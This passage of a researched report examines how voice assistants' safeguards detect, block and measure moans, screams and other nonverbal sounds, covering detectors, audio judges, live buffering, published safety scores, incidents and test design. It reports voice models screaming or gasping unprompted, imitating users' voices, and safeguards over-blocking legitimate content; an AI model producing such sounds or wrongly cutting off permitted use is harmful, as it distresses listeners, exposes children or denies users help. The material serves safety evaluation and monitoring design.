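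These errors can affect distressing sounds. LAION's *Procedural voice captions with detected vocal bursts*, a demonstration of an earlier version, includes two synthetic clips of characters screaming in pain. In one, the locator found no vocal burst, and a separate check of the whole sentence produced only the label "trembling whimper". In the other, the locator found several bursts, but the classifier labeled them as surprised gasps and slaps to the face.

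None of these tests covers malfunctions. DramaBox's screams and sighs were meant to be recognizable, but the distorted screech in the answer about download speeds may not resemble anything in a detector's training data. A separate check for sudden loudness or distortion might catch such sounds more reliably than a detector that classifies sounds by type.

### Audio-language models as judges

Unlike a small detector, an audio-language model can apply a written policy to a sound without training on labeled examples. It can also take the conversation into account, which should help it make distinctions that can't be made from the sound alone, provided it can recognize the sound.

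General models recognize some nonverbal sounds much better than others. In *SCENEBench* (2026), models chose among five labels for 4,006 short clips. GPT-4o recognized 91.5% of coughs and 72.1% of cries. Gemini recognized 65.2% of cries but only 7.5% of yawns, which is worse than guessing. Audio Flamingo, an open model from Nvidia, recognized no yawns but at least 90% of each of the other sounds. The test had no moans or screams, but its results suggest that a model that recognizes laughs won't necessarily recognize moans.

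Specialized models tend to detect vocal sounds better than large audio models do. *Xing-Audio-NVVASR* reports that a small dedicated recognizer detected breathing better than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on four benchmarks, by 3 to 12 F1 points. Cao and colleagues also found that their specialized model, built on a 0.6-billion-parameter recognizer, located vocal sounds better than the large audio models they tested.

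*NVMOS* (Mai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with human experts. Three experts rated the quality of laughs, sighs and other sounds in recorded and generated speech, giving 0 if the sound was barely audible or absent. Correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of five general models, had a correlation of only 0.47 with the experts' average rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Xue and colleagues used to judge speech generators, reached 0.38. A small model that Mai and colleagues trained for the task reached 0.70.

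These ratings measured quality, not whether a sound breaks a policy. But the general models also made more basic mistakes. They sometimes missed a clear sigh, gave high scores to sounds that weren't there, or mistook a sneeze for laughter. Mai and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the text or on how natural the speech is overall, rather than on the brief sound itself.

Other research supports that suspicion. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested whether voice systems act differently when they receive audio instead of only its transcript. Of 23 systems, 11 did so more than a text-only comparison system. Nearly all the effect came from test items that stated the rule the system should apply, so a developer using a judge should probably name the restricted sounds in its instructions. The instructions for AudioGuard's competitors did not name these sounds.

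Judging whether a moan expresses pain or pleasure also requires some ability to recognize emotion. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could identify seven emotions in 280 recordings of people speaking. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing, so a judge would probably have to rely heavily on the conversation.

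The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) created 24,000 spoken dialogues with one unsafe turn in each and had models score their safety from 0 to 1. They measured a model's sensitivity by how far its average score fell for the kind of unsafe dialogue it detected least well. Rewording the instructions changed sensitivity by up to 0.4. In the main comparison, a text-only model with a perfect transcript had a sensitivity of 0.457, compared with 0.280 for the best audio-language model. With Whisper's transcripts, the text-only model's sensitivity fell to about 0.28. The unsafe material in these dialogues was mostly in the words, so the test shows little about wordless sounds.

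Small detectors are usually faster. LAION's detector processes about 16 segments a second on one graphics processor with its 7-billion-parameter encoder. A version with a 110-million-parameter encoder should be faster but is less accurate, correctly naming 39.3% of recorded sounds compared with 46.6% for the larger version. In *SCENEBench*, Audio Flamingo typically took 0.8 seconds per clip, while a model called Desta took 6.8 seconds, and more than a minute for the slowest tenth of clips. AudioGuard was faster than Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio but slower than two of the open models. The comparison with Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio is rough because their times included sending the audio over the internet.

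A detector's explanation is usually just a label, a score and perhaps a time, which is enough for a reviewer to find the sound and listen to it. A judge can write out its reasons, which could help reviewers understand how it applied the policy. However, Mai and colleagues found that these explanations sometimes did not match what people heard.

The two methods could also work together, with a low-threshold detector picking out suspicious clips and a judge then considering the detector's label, the transcript and the conversation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Explicit*, tested part of this idea on short videos. They lightly retrained an audio-language model on 300 sexual or violent clips to describe sounds in words, then gave its descriptions to a larger model along with the images and transcript. The full system identified harmful videos with 91.1% accuracy, compared with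 89.3% without the sound descriptions. The gain might be larger for a voice assistant, which has no images, but nobody appears to have tested the combination on generated speech.

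## Acting on a detector during a live conversation

In a live conversation, the listener may hear a sound almost as soon as the model generates it. Many vocal sounds last less than half a second, and GPT-4o could start answering within 232 milliseconds, according to OpenAI. Detectors tend to do better with more audio, as Lovenia and colleagues found with pornographic soundtracks, but a voice assistant has little time to collect it, so its developer has to trade accuracy against delay.

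### Before, during or after playback

| When the check happens | What the listener has heard when the alarm comes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before playback, while a buffer holds the audio | Nothing, if the buffer is long enough | Slower replies |
| During playback, with a cut-off | Often all of a gasp, or the start of a longer moan | Abrupt stops |
| After the conversation | Everything | No protection for that listener |

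A buffer can add delay that faster computers won't remove. *DarkStream* (2025) describes a system that disguises a speaker's voice in real time. The system's delay grew almost in step with the amount of upcoming audio it waited for. When it waited for 280 milliseconds, the total delay exceeded about 320 milliseconds, the paper's limit for conversation, even though the processing ran more than 100 times faster than real time. A detector that needs a full second of live audio would exceed that limit several times over.

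The delay can be much shorter if the model generates speech faster than the speech plays. OpenAI says in its developer reference that its server does this, so some audio reaches the user's device before its turn to play. Suppose that the model generates audio *r* times as fast as it plays, that a sound runs from *a* to *b* seconds into the reply, and that a check takes *c* seconds once the sound is complete. If playback starts immediately, the check finishes in time when

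*b*/*r* + *c* < *a*.

Suppose the model generates speech three times as fast as it plays (*r* = 3) and each check takes 0.3 seconds (*c* = 0.3). The check on a gasp from 2.0 to 2.4 seconds into the reply finishes at 1.1 seconds, before the gasp plays. The check on a gasp from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds finishes at 0.5 seconds, when the listener has already heard most of it. Delaying playback by slightly more than 0.3 seconds would be enough to block that gasp too. If the model generates speech only as fast as it plays (*r* = 1), the check can never finish before the sound starts playing unless playback is delayed.

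Chained systems can check one piece of speech while another plays. *X-Talk* (2025) describes a chained system that splits long replies into short clauses for some speech generators and plays them in sequence. A developer could run a sound detector on each clause while the previous one plays, so that only the first check would add a delay. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for text, which checks each sentence before releasing it, while the language model writes the next. The system caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. Wordless sounds have no sentence boundaries, so an audio version would have to divide the reply at pauses or at fixed intervals.

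The check also has to keep up with playback. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that when a text model is faster than its safety check, a buffer mainly delays the start of the reply, and the rest appears at the speed of the check. That is tolerable for text, but it would leave gaps in speech. AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds per clip on average, so it could probably keep up with a series of five-second clips, though the first would start about 1.42 seconds late. Kang and colleagues designed it so that developers can run the sound detector alone, which should be faster.

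A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk* quotes Microsoft's documentation for a text service. By default, the service buffers text until it passes the filter, but customers can choose a filter that runs asynchronously.

Buffering is probably hardest for models like GPT-Live that listen and speak at the same time. Such a model has to react when a user interrupts, so it can't usefully generate speech far in advance. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI kept buffering to a minimum and had to deliver every slice of audio on schedule. OpenAI also separated the audio path from slower work, such as calls to other models, so that this work couldn't delay the speech. A safety check on the slower side could stop a scream only after it had started playing.

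Uberti and Malkani also say that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still process conversations as separate user and assistant messages. A server builds these messages from partial transcripts and timing, and can revise the newest one as more speech arrives. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking may not become a message. A short moan at the same point could therefore be missing from what those safety systems receive.

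OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes a transcript check that developers who build their own voice agents can use to cut off a reply. By default, it runs after every 100 characters, or roughly seven seconds of speech at an ordinary pace. The transcript usually arrives before the speech plays, so the check can often act before the user hears the offending words, but it would miss a moan that the transcript omits. With WebSocket, one of the two standard connection types, the developer's own software receives and plays the audio, so the developer could add a sound detector there. After an alarm, the software must also stop its own playback, or the user will hear the rest of the moan even though the model has stopped generating.

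### The voice check in GPT-4o

GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice by mistake. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI's voice check, which analyzed the audio itself during live replies, blocked such output and ended the conversation.

OpenAI reports that its detector has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 over a conversation in English. The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model copied a voice from its prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI doesn't report how much of a wrong voice the user hears before the block.

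The precision might be much lower in ordinary use, where wrong voices are probably rarer than in the test. OpenAI doesn't say what proportion of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. As an illustration, if half of them did, a precision of 0.96 would imply a false-positive rate of about 4%. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations contained a wrong voice, about 0.2% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

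OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for GPT-4o's music filters. Music usually lasts several seconds and often has a steady beat, so it gives a filter more evidence than a gasp does.

An unapproved voice is easier to detect than an unacceptable moan. OpenAI has recordings of each approved voice, so the classifier can compare the output with a known reference, but nobody has a comparable reference for every acceptable or unacceptable moan. A wrong voice also tends to persist from one sentence to the next, which gives the classifier repeated chances to detect it. Finally, a voice outside the approved list is always wrong, while whether a moan is acceptable depends on the conversation.

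A scream might distort even an approved voice enough to fail the check, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

### How false alarms add up

If restricted sounds are rare, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends mostly on its false-positive rate. The table uses an invented example of 1,000,000 replies, 100 of which contain a restricted sound. The detector catches 90 of them. The last column assumes a reviewer spends ten seconds on each alarm.

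| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Time to review every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 0.2% | 139 hours |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8% | 3 hours |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% | 32 minutes |

Even in the last row, more than half of the interruptions would be mistakes. The example is also optimistic, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms usually lowers recall, as it did for LAION's vocal burst locator.

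In this example, a detector that performed as well as Roblox's did on abusive English speech, with a 1% false-positive rate, would catch 68 of the 100 sounds and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That means fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

These rates apply to whole replies, but a live detector may check each reply many times. Checking five minutes of generated speech every half second takes 600 checks. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, about 6% of such conversations would have at least one false alarm. The true share would probably be lower because neighbouring checks cover similar audio, so their errors tend to coincide.

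Text checks can raise many false alarms when they judge a reply before it is complete. Yu and colleagues counted a harmless reply as a false alarm if a check flagged it at any point while it was incomplete. On their own benchmark, three checks designed for complete replies flagged between 45% and 59% of the harmless ones. *SentGuard*, which they trained on incomplete replies, had an average false alarm rate of 7.41% across five benchmarks. A sound detector for live use may similarly need training on the beginnings of sounds, because the first 200 milliseconds of a laugh, for example, could resemble a gasp.

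A second detector can remove many false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the developer acts only if both raise an alarm. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 81% of the sounds and raise about one false alarm per million replies. In practice, detectors trained on similar recordings will make many of the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

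The second check takes time, but the product could pause the audio at the first alarm and resume if the second detector did not confirm it. A false alarm would then cause only a short pause, so the first detector could use a lower threshold. *X-Talk* already does something similar when a user starts to speak, stopping playback at once and then verifying what the user said.

### Matching the response to the confidence

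The GPT-Live system can steer or interrupt a reply or end the call, but OpenAI doesn't publish the confidence threshold for each action. The following table shows one plausible arrangement, which also includes lowering the volume and human review.

| Response | When to use it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the volume | Any sudden loud sound | A quieter phrase |
| Steer the reply | A weak alarm | A slightly different reply |
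| Interrupt | A strong alarm | A lost reply |
| End the call | Repeated strong alarms, or a sexual sound in a childlike voice | A lost conversation |
| Send to human review | Uncertain cases, and a sample of the rest | Staff time and some loss of privacy |

Capping the volume makes a scream less startling, and software can do it within milliseconds because it doesn't have to classify the sound first. A cap does little about a moan, which can be just as sexual when quiet.

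Steering can prevent another sound, but it can't remove one that the listener has already heard. After a weak alarm, the system could add an instruction to continue calmly and without sound effects.

Interrupting a model as it speaks may make its safety behaviour less reliable. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence of this in GPT-4o when audio interrupted the model, but doesn't describe testing interruptions by its own safety system. A developer should therefore check how the model behaves when it resumes.

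Ending the call could leave a person without help when they need it. Someone in labour, for example, might scream in pain while asking an assistant what to do. A detector that received both sides of the call could attribute those screams to the model and hang up. The check on the model's voice should therefore receive only audio the model generated. Kang and colleagues recommend monitoring the user's audio too, but a user who screams may need help rather than a penalty.

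The same caution applies to penalties for repeated alarms. OpenAI says its monitors for conversations about biological and chemical threats may make GPT-Live work less well for users who repeatedly abuse it. A similar penalty for screams would be unfair to someone whose assistant screams because of a malfunction, so a developer should first check whether the user requested the sound.

Human reviewers need the audio, but a product may not have kept it. OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents leaves audio out of the local conversation history by default, and an interrupted reply has no final transcript. If an alarm cuts off a moan, the reviewer could therefore have nothing to assess. Saving a few seconds of audio around each alarm would solve this, but the recording may include private conversation, so the developer needs the user's permission and a deletion date.

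### When context changes the verdict

A detector that scores only the sound could flag vocalizations that suit their context, such as screams in a horror story, moans and screams in a simulation that trains midwives, grunts in a tennis game, or sexual sounds that an adult service provides to adults who have asked for them. In a homework app, most of the same sounds would be a malfunction or a violation.

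The simplest remedy is to set the rules separately for each product. With adjustable rules like AudioGuard's, a tennis game could ignore grunts but still block sexual speech. It is harder to set rules for a general assistant because the same user may ask for a horror story and then for help with taxes.

Adding the transcript helps identify sexual sounds, because sexual words make it more likely that a moan is sexual too. The same logic can fail for screams. A rule that blocked a scream only when the words were also violent would block a fitting scream in a horror story and allow an out-of-place one in an answer about download speeds. Violent words should often count as a reason to allow a scream, at least when the user has asked for fiction.

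A childbirth simulation for medical training may include moaning and references to intimate parts of the body. The sound detector and the text classifier could both score it as sexual, and their agreement would make the system more confident in a mistake. The user's original request or the product's stated purpose would be better evidence.

A developer could test for such mistakes with harmless but alarming clips like those in Kang and colleagues' benchmark. For spoken content in English, the benchmark has 4,275 of these clips and an equal number of unsafe ones. The developer could take the test clips from the product's own stories, games and lessons.

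A user's age can justify a stricter threshold, but the product may estimate it wrongly. If it misclassifies an adult as a teenager, it could cut off the end of a horror story. A teenager using a parent's account would get the adult setting. Several people may also be listening to one device, including children who never speak to it.

A product should block any output from its own model that combines a childlike voice with a sexual sound, whatever the listener's age. Kang and colleagues found that audio-language models often recognized sexual or other harmful content in the words but failed to identify the voice as a child's. A product that relied on such a model might therefore apply its ordinary adult rule to the most serious cases.

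### How the errors become visible

Users will hear some false alarms as laughter that stops halfway or a story that cuts off at its most dramatic point. Laughter is likely to be flagged by mistake because LAION's newer detector most often misclassified synthetic panting as chuckling, and the reverse error seems plausible. OpenAI says GPT-Live makes small sounds such as "mhmm" to show that it is paying attention. A detector that misclassified these as moans could interrupt the assistant while it was only listening.

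User complaints are an unreliable measure of both missed detections and false alarms. A user who hears an unexpected scream has a clear reason to complain, but one whose call is cut off by a false alarm may blame the internet connection. A short explanation after each interruption, with a button to report a mistake, would make false alarms easier to count.

Errors may also affect some groups of users more than others. In tests with multilingual recordings, GPT-4o's voice check performed differently across languages. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation could disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary. Yet the published precision for other languages was 0.95, almost the same as for English. That figure covers a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages, so results could be poor in a few of them despite the good average.

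The text classifier in a combined system can also be less accurate in some languages than in others. Kang and colleagues trained their transcript classifier only on English, where it reached an F1 of 0.862. In the other 16 languages, F1 ranged from 0.562 in Hindi to 0.692 in French. A rule that relied on the words to distinguish a sexual moan from a painful one would probably make more mistakes in Hindi than in English.

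Roblox set a separate threshold for each language, which kept false alarm rates similar across languages, but recall still varied widely. Roblox would not learn about the differences in recall from users' complaints about wrongful blocks.

The model's voice could also matter, since a detector might mistake a naturally breathy voice for panting. A company that offers a few preset voices can test the detector on each one and adjust the threshold for that voice, but one that lets customers clone voices can't test them all in advance.

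A developer can find many of these errors before the detector interrupts anyone. Uberti and Malkani describe a silent trial of GPT-Live, in which OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice sessions to the new system while users still heard the old one. A sound detector could likewise run on a product's live output without interrupting it. Reviewers could then listen to the flagged audio, where they had permission, and count how many laughs, sobs and story endings the detector would have cut off.

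## Measuring how often the sounds get through

No developer or outside researcher appears to have published how often sexual or violent nonverbal vocalizations get past a deployed voice model's safeguards. Developers publish safety scores, but these mostly measure words, and the test prompts don't represent ordinary use. News reports and forum posts show that the sounds occur, but not how often. The closest published measurement is of models that turn written descriptions into sound effects, and it covers only sounds the testers asked for.

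### A test of sound-effect generators

*TTA-Bench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten openly available text-to-audio models on 300 descriptions of harmful sounds in five categories. Each model generated one clip per description. People listened to all 3,000 clips and labeled each one toxic, non-toxic or uncertain. "Toxic" meant that a sound expressed aggression, discomfort or socially inappropriate behaviour, even without words. The table shows the share of clips labeled toxic in the two most relevant categories.

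| Category | Lowest model | Average of ten models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 43.3% | 75.7% | 95.0% |
| Violence and self-harm | 70.0% | 89.7% | 98.3% |

These figures show that such models usually produce a harmful sound when someone asks for one. A voice assistant that refuses most such requests should produce these sounds much less often, and even less often in ordinary conversation.

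A low rate in this test doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safer, because a failed attempt at a moan gets the same score as a refusal. AudioLDM had the lowest rate in both categories. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to content filtering, but AudioLDM may just be bad at generating human voices. In a separate test with descriptions of people making sounds, software found no recognizable male or female voice in 75.3% of AudioLDM's clips.

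Each category had only 60 clips per model, so the results are also imprecise. AudioLDM's 43.3% is 26 clips out of 60, which is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 56%. Because every description was of a harmful sound, the test doesn't measure how often the models would produce a moan or scream that nobody requested.

### What developers' test scores measure

OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's spoken answers when it tested their safety, except where it had to evaluate the audio directly, as in its tests for unapproved voices. The web and PDF versions of the GPT-4o system card give different results, and the PDF is also internally inconsistent.

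| GPT-4o test | Where the figures appear | Text answers | Audio answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe content | Web version, PDF appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Avoided unsafe content | PDF main text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Didn't refuse harmless requests | Web version, PDF appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Didn't refuse harmless requests | PDF main text | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The main text of OpenAI's PDF implies that about 7% of the audio answers were unsafe, while the web version implies almost none. This discrepancy matters less for wordless sounds, because a moan missing from the transcript would not have lowered either score.

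The appendix also gives audio scores for narrower categories, including 0.98 for sexual content involving minors, 0.99 for illegal sexual content and 1.0 for violent wrongdoing. OpenAI gives most scores to two decimal places, so the 1.0 could be rounded from anything above about 0.995, which would allow up to about one unsafe answer in 200.

OpenAI suggested supplementing transcript scores with audio classifiers, but it published results from such a classifier only for unapproved voices, not for moans or screams.

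The test questions may also have been too clean to provoke a malfunction. OpenAI generated them with a TTS system, and it warns that real users' speech has background noise, overlapping voices and more varied intonation. In a footnote, it links some cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice to short, often inaudible messages, which users tended to send when they were in a noisy place, such as a car, or had coughed. If screams have similar triggers, clear synthetic questions would rarely set them off. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that reading text prompts aloud tests a safety system on little beyond the transcript.

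OpenAI's July 2026 tests of GPT-Live came closer to real use. One set used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. The other used prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted into speech. The table compares GPT-Live with the models behind its predecessor, Advanced Voice. Paying users get GPT-Live-1 by default, and free users get the mini version.

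| Test | Advanced Voice | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, real users' prompts | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content, synthetic prompts | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gore, synthetic prompts | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

GPT-Live-1's other scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 on real users' prompts and from 0.84 to 1.00 on synthetic ones. OpenAI gives no score for gore on real users' prompts. It says the mini model's decline from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content is not statistically significant, but doesn't give the number of prompts.

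If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, GPT-Live-1 failed on about 3% of the prompts about sexual content and gore. OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult and warns that the scores don't reflect how often failures happen in real use. For example, if 1 in 1,000 real requests were as difficult as the test prompts, a 3% failure rate on those would amount to 3 unsafe replies per 100,000 requests.

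The choice of prompts also makes it harder to compare models. OpenAI built the tests that use real users' prompts around cases where Advanced Voice was not yet giving ideal answers. A new model that was no better overall could still score higher on these tests, because it would make some of its mistakes on prompts the tests don't include.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders heard the replies, which is the more serious problem for wordless sounds. It describes transcribing the users' recordings, generating a response and evaluating that response for safety. If the graders read a transcript, the improvement on gore from 0.61 to 0.97 applies to gory descriptions and is almost no evidence about screams. The card also doesn't say how common unsafe conversations are in real use.

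The scores are already somewhat out of date. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announce GPT-Live-1.1 for developers on November 19, with better pronunciation, more consistent accents and more accurate transcription in multilingual conversations. A change to how a model pronounces words could also change the other sounds it makes, so the rate at which these sounds get through would need to be measured again for each version.

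Outside researchers have mostly tested how voice models respond to harmful spoken requests. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight speech models with natural voices in five languages. The models gave unsafe answers even when nobody was trying to trick them, and did so more often in languages other than English. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) scores whether a model refuses harmful requests and how toxic its answers are. Both measures could miss a groan that follows a refusal.

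Giving the judge the audio doesn't solve this if its instructions are about words. Some of the AI judges that Ivry and Watanabe tested received only audio, but the general instructions listed mainly verbal harms, such as threatening language and harassment. A moan would have to count as "inappropriate content", the vaguest item on the list.

### Reported incidents

Reports of voice models moaning, gasping or screaming describe three situations. The product may allow the sound, a user may get the model to make a sound that the product's rules forbid, or the model may make the sound without being asked. Only the last two are failures, and they need different remedies.

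The best-known scream, from Grok 3's "unhinged" voice, was permitted. The technology news site The Decoder lists "unhinged" among the personalities that xAI offered, along with an adults-only "sexy" mode that imitates a phone sex operator. The AI researcher Riley Goodside, who posted the recording, wrote that he had asked the voice to yell louder. After the scream, the voice insulted him and hung up. TechRadar reproduced his post but made the scream seem spontaneous by describing the voice as becoming frustrated and finally snapping.

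Even when a product permits a sound for adults, it fails if a child hears that sound. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that teenagers could easily reach Grok's adult features, including companions designed for erotic roleplay. The assessment doesn't measure how often teenagers hear sexual sounds when using these features.

ChatGPT has produced sounds both with and without a request. Futurism reports that soon after the public release of its voice mode, users discovered it would scream on command. It is unclear whether this broke OpenAI's rules, since a scream isn't necessarily violent. Futurism also quotes a reviewer who asked for the sound of a balloon and heard a loud pop followed by "an uncanny gasping noise", which he hadn't requested.

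| Incident | Did the user ask for the sound? | Did the product allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's 30-second scream | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's scream on command | Yes | Unclear |
| ChatGPT's gasp after the balloon | No, the user wanted a different sound | Probably, as a gasp alone is harmless |
| ChatGPT's screech in an answer about download speeds | No | Unclear, but evidently a malfunction |
| ChatGPT's scream in an answer about nightmares | No, though the user had mentioned screams | Unclear, but evidently a malfunction |

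*Chat GPT Advance Voice Glitch*, the post that describes the scream during the answer about nightmares, also reports that the voice sang like an opera singer and turned into a man's voice. OpenAI's check for unapproved voices should have caught the change to a man's voice if it was running. The post has no recording, so it is impossible to tell whether the check failed or the user misremembered.

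OpenAI has confirmed that unrequested sounds occur. In its release notes for June 7, 2025, which Devicebase (2025) reproduces, it mentions "rare hallucinations" that sound like advertisements, gibberish or background music. The Decoder reports that one user heard an advertisement mid-conversation, although OpenAI didn't run any. OpenAI doesn't mention moans or screams in the notes, and it doesn't define "rare".

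Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents, because the number of unreported sounds and the number of replies the products generated are both unknown. Suppose a product generates 100 million replies a week. If 1 in 10 million contained a scream, it would produce about ten screams a week, enough for an occasional viral recording. If 1 in 10,000 did, it would produce 10,000 a week, but most listeners wouldn't have been recording and many wouldn't post about it, so news coverage could look much the same.

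Counting articles is even less informative, because several can cover the same incident. DailyAI and Futurism covered the same complaints about ChatGPT, and TechRadar and The Decoder covered the same Grok recording. None of the incidents above involves Google's Gemini, but this isn't evidence that Gemini generates screams less often, because it may have had fewer voice users, or its users may have been less inclined to post recordings.

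### Designing a direct test

A direct test would generate many replies, save the audio as the listener would hear it, and have people identify the restricted sounds. It should use at least three kinds of conversation:

- requests for sounds that the product's rules forbid
- ordinary conversations in which nobody requests a sound
- conversations in which a groan or scream is acceptable, such as a horror story

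The third kind shows how often the safeguards block sounds they should allow. The ordinary conversations should include coughs, interruptions, traffic noise and nearly silent messages, given what OpenAI found about unintended voices. They should also vary in length and language.

The tester should report separate rates for forbidden requests and ordinary conversations, because a combined rate depends on how many of each the test includes. If 20% of 500 forbidden requests produced a sound and none of 500 ordinary conversations did, the combined rate would be 10%. With 9,500 ordinary conversations, it would be 1%, even though the product hadn't changed.

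A developer that knows how often users request forbidden sounds can estimate the rate in real use. If *q* is the share of replies that follow such a request, *r*₁ is the slip-through rate for those replies and *r*₂ is the rate for all others, the overall rate is

*qr*₁ + (1 − *q*)*r*₂.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 replies follows a request for a forbidden sound, that 10% of these replies contain the sound, and that 1 in 10,000 other replies also contains it. About 2 in 10,000 replies then contain the sound, and only half of those follow a request for it, so better refusals could eliminate at most half of the cases.

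The developer should also save the audio both as the model generates it and as it reaches the user's device. If 40 of 10,000 replies contained a restricted sound when they left the model and 6 still did when they reached the user, the safeguards stopped 85% of the sounds and the slip-through rate was 0.06%. Comparing the same replies at both points is better than running the test twice, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The developer should separately count any moan that the system cut off halfway, since the user still heard part of it.

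Outside researchers can usually record only the audio that reaches the user's device, so they can measure how often the sounds get through but can't tell whether a low rate is due to the model or its safeguards. Red teaming with the safeguards off, which OpenAI did for GPT-Live, helps find weaknesses but doesn't show how many of these sounds users hear.

People should judge the recordings, at least until an automated judge has proved reliable on these sounds. *VoxSafeBench* cites an earlier study in which leading models detected risks in tone and other nonverbal features only slightly better than chance. The listeners should not know which product they are hearing, what kind of conversation the clip came from or whether the safeguards were on, because someone who knows that a user asked for a moan is more likely to mistake a sigh for one.

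Listeners need the conversation to decide whether a sound broke the rules, so the tester can ask them for two judgements. The listener first hears the audio alone and marks any moan, scream or similar sound, then reads the conversation and decides whether the rules allow it. Recording both answers would also show whether listeners disagree about the sound or the rules.

Wang and colleagues used a labeling method that would be practical to copy. Two people rated each clip independently, and if they disagreed, others rated it until there was a majority. This took 6,714 labels for 3,000 clips. Two labels per clip would make 6,000, so at most 714 clips needed a third listener, and the first two must have agreed on at least 76% of the clips.

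That agreement is less impressive than it seems. Listeners labeled about 87% of the clips toxic overall. Two people who each chose "toxic" at random 87% of the time, and "non-toxic" otherwise, would agree on about 77% of clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa is even more important when the sounds are rare. Suppose two listeners each flag 10 of 10,000 replies, but only 5 are the same. They agree on 99.9% of the replies, mostly because nearly all of them contain none of the sounds. Kappa is only about 0.5, which better reflects their disagreement about the flagged replies.

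Listeners may also stop paying attention if almost every clip is harmless. To detect this, the tester can mix in clips with known moans and screams and count how many each listener catches. When Wang and colleagues collected ratings of sound quality, they similarly included 30 clips that listeners had already heard to check the raters' consistency.

*RedVox* documents psychological difficulties in collecting harmful speech, and some participants had trouble finding a private place to say harmful things aloud. People who listen to sexual sounds and screams for hours will also need privacy, and they should be able to stop.

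### How many replies to test

A small test with no restricted sounds can easily give false reassurance. If the true rate is *p* and the replies are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean replies, the tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1%. A product with a rate just under that limit could still produce almost 10,000 restricted sounds per million replies.

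| Replies tested, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate | Sounds per million replies at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A tester needs about 30,000 replies with no restricted sounds to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a test of 300 replies would find no restricted sounds 97% of the time. One restricted sound among the 30,000 replies would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1 in 6,300. The tester would then need about 47,000 replies in total, with no more than one restricted sound, to bring the bound back below 1 in 10,000.

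The replies also have to be reasonably independent. A malfunction may affect several replies in the same conversation, so 300 conversations of 100 replies each provide less information than 30,000 separate conversations. If *m* is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.01, 30,000 replies give about as much information as 15,000 independent ones, and the upper bound doubles to about 1 in 5,000. Testing only short conversations would avoid this problem but could miss malfunctions that develop later in a call.

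Listening to thirty thousand ten-second replies would take one person about 83 hours. Wang and colleagues paid 0.45 yuan for each toxicity label. At that rate, two labels per reply would cost about 27,000 yuan, or a little under $4,000. Longer replies and higher wages could easily multiply that cost, but it would probably still be small for a company with millions of voice users.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

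A developer could test far more replies by running a sound detector over them, but the share that the detector flags isn't the share that contains a restricted sound. The flagged share, *a*, includes correct detections and false alarms. If π is the true share, *R* is the detector's recall and *F* is its false-positive rate, then

*a* = π*R* + (1 − π)*F*, and so π = (*a* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of replies and has a recall of 0.90. Researchers often report specificity, the share of harmless clips that a detector correctly leaves alone, instead of the false-positive rate. If its specificity is 0.998, the false-positive rate is 0.2%, and the true share is

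(0.005 − 0.002) / (0.90 − 0.002) ≈ 0.0033, or 0.33%.

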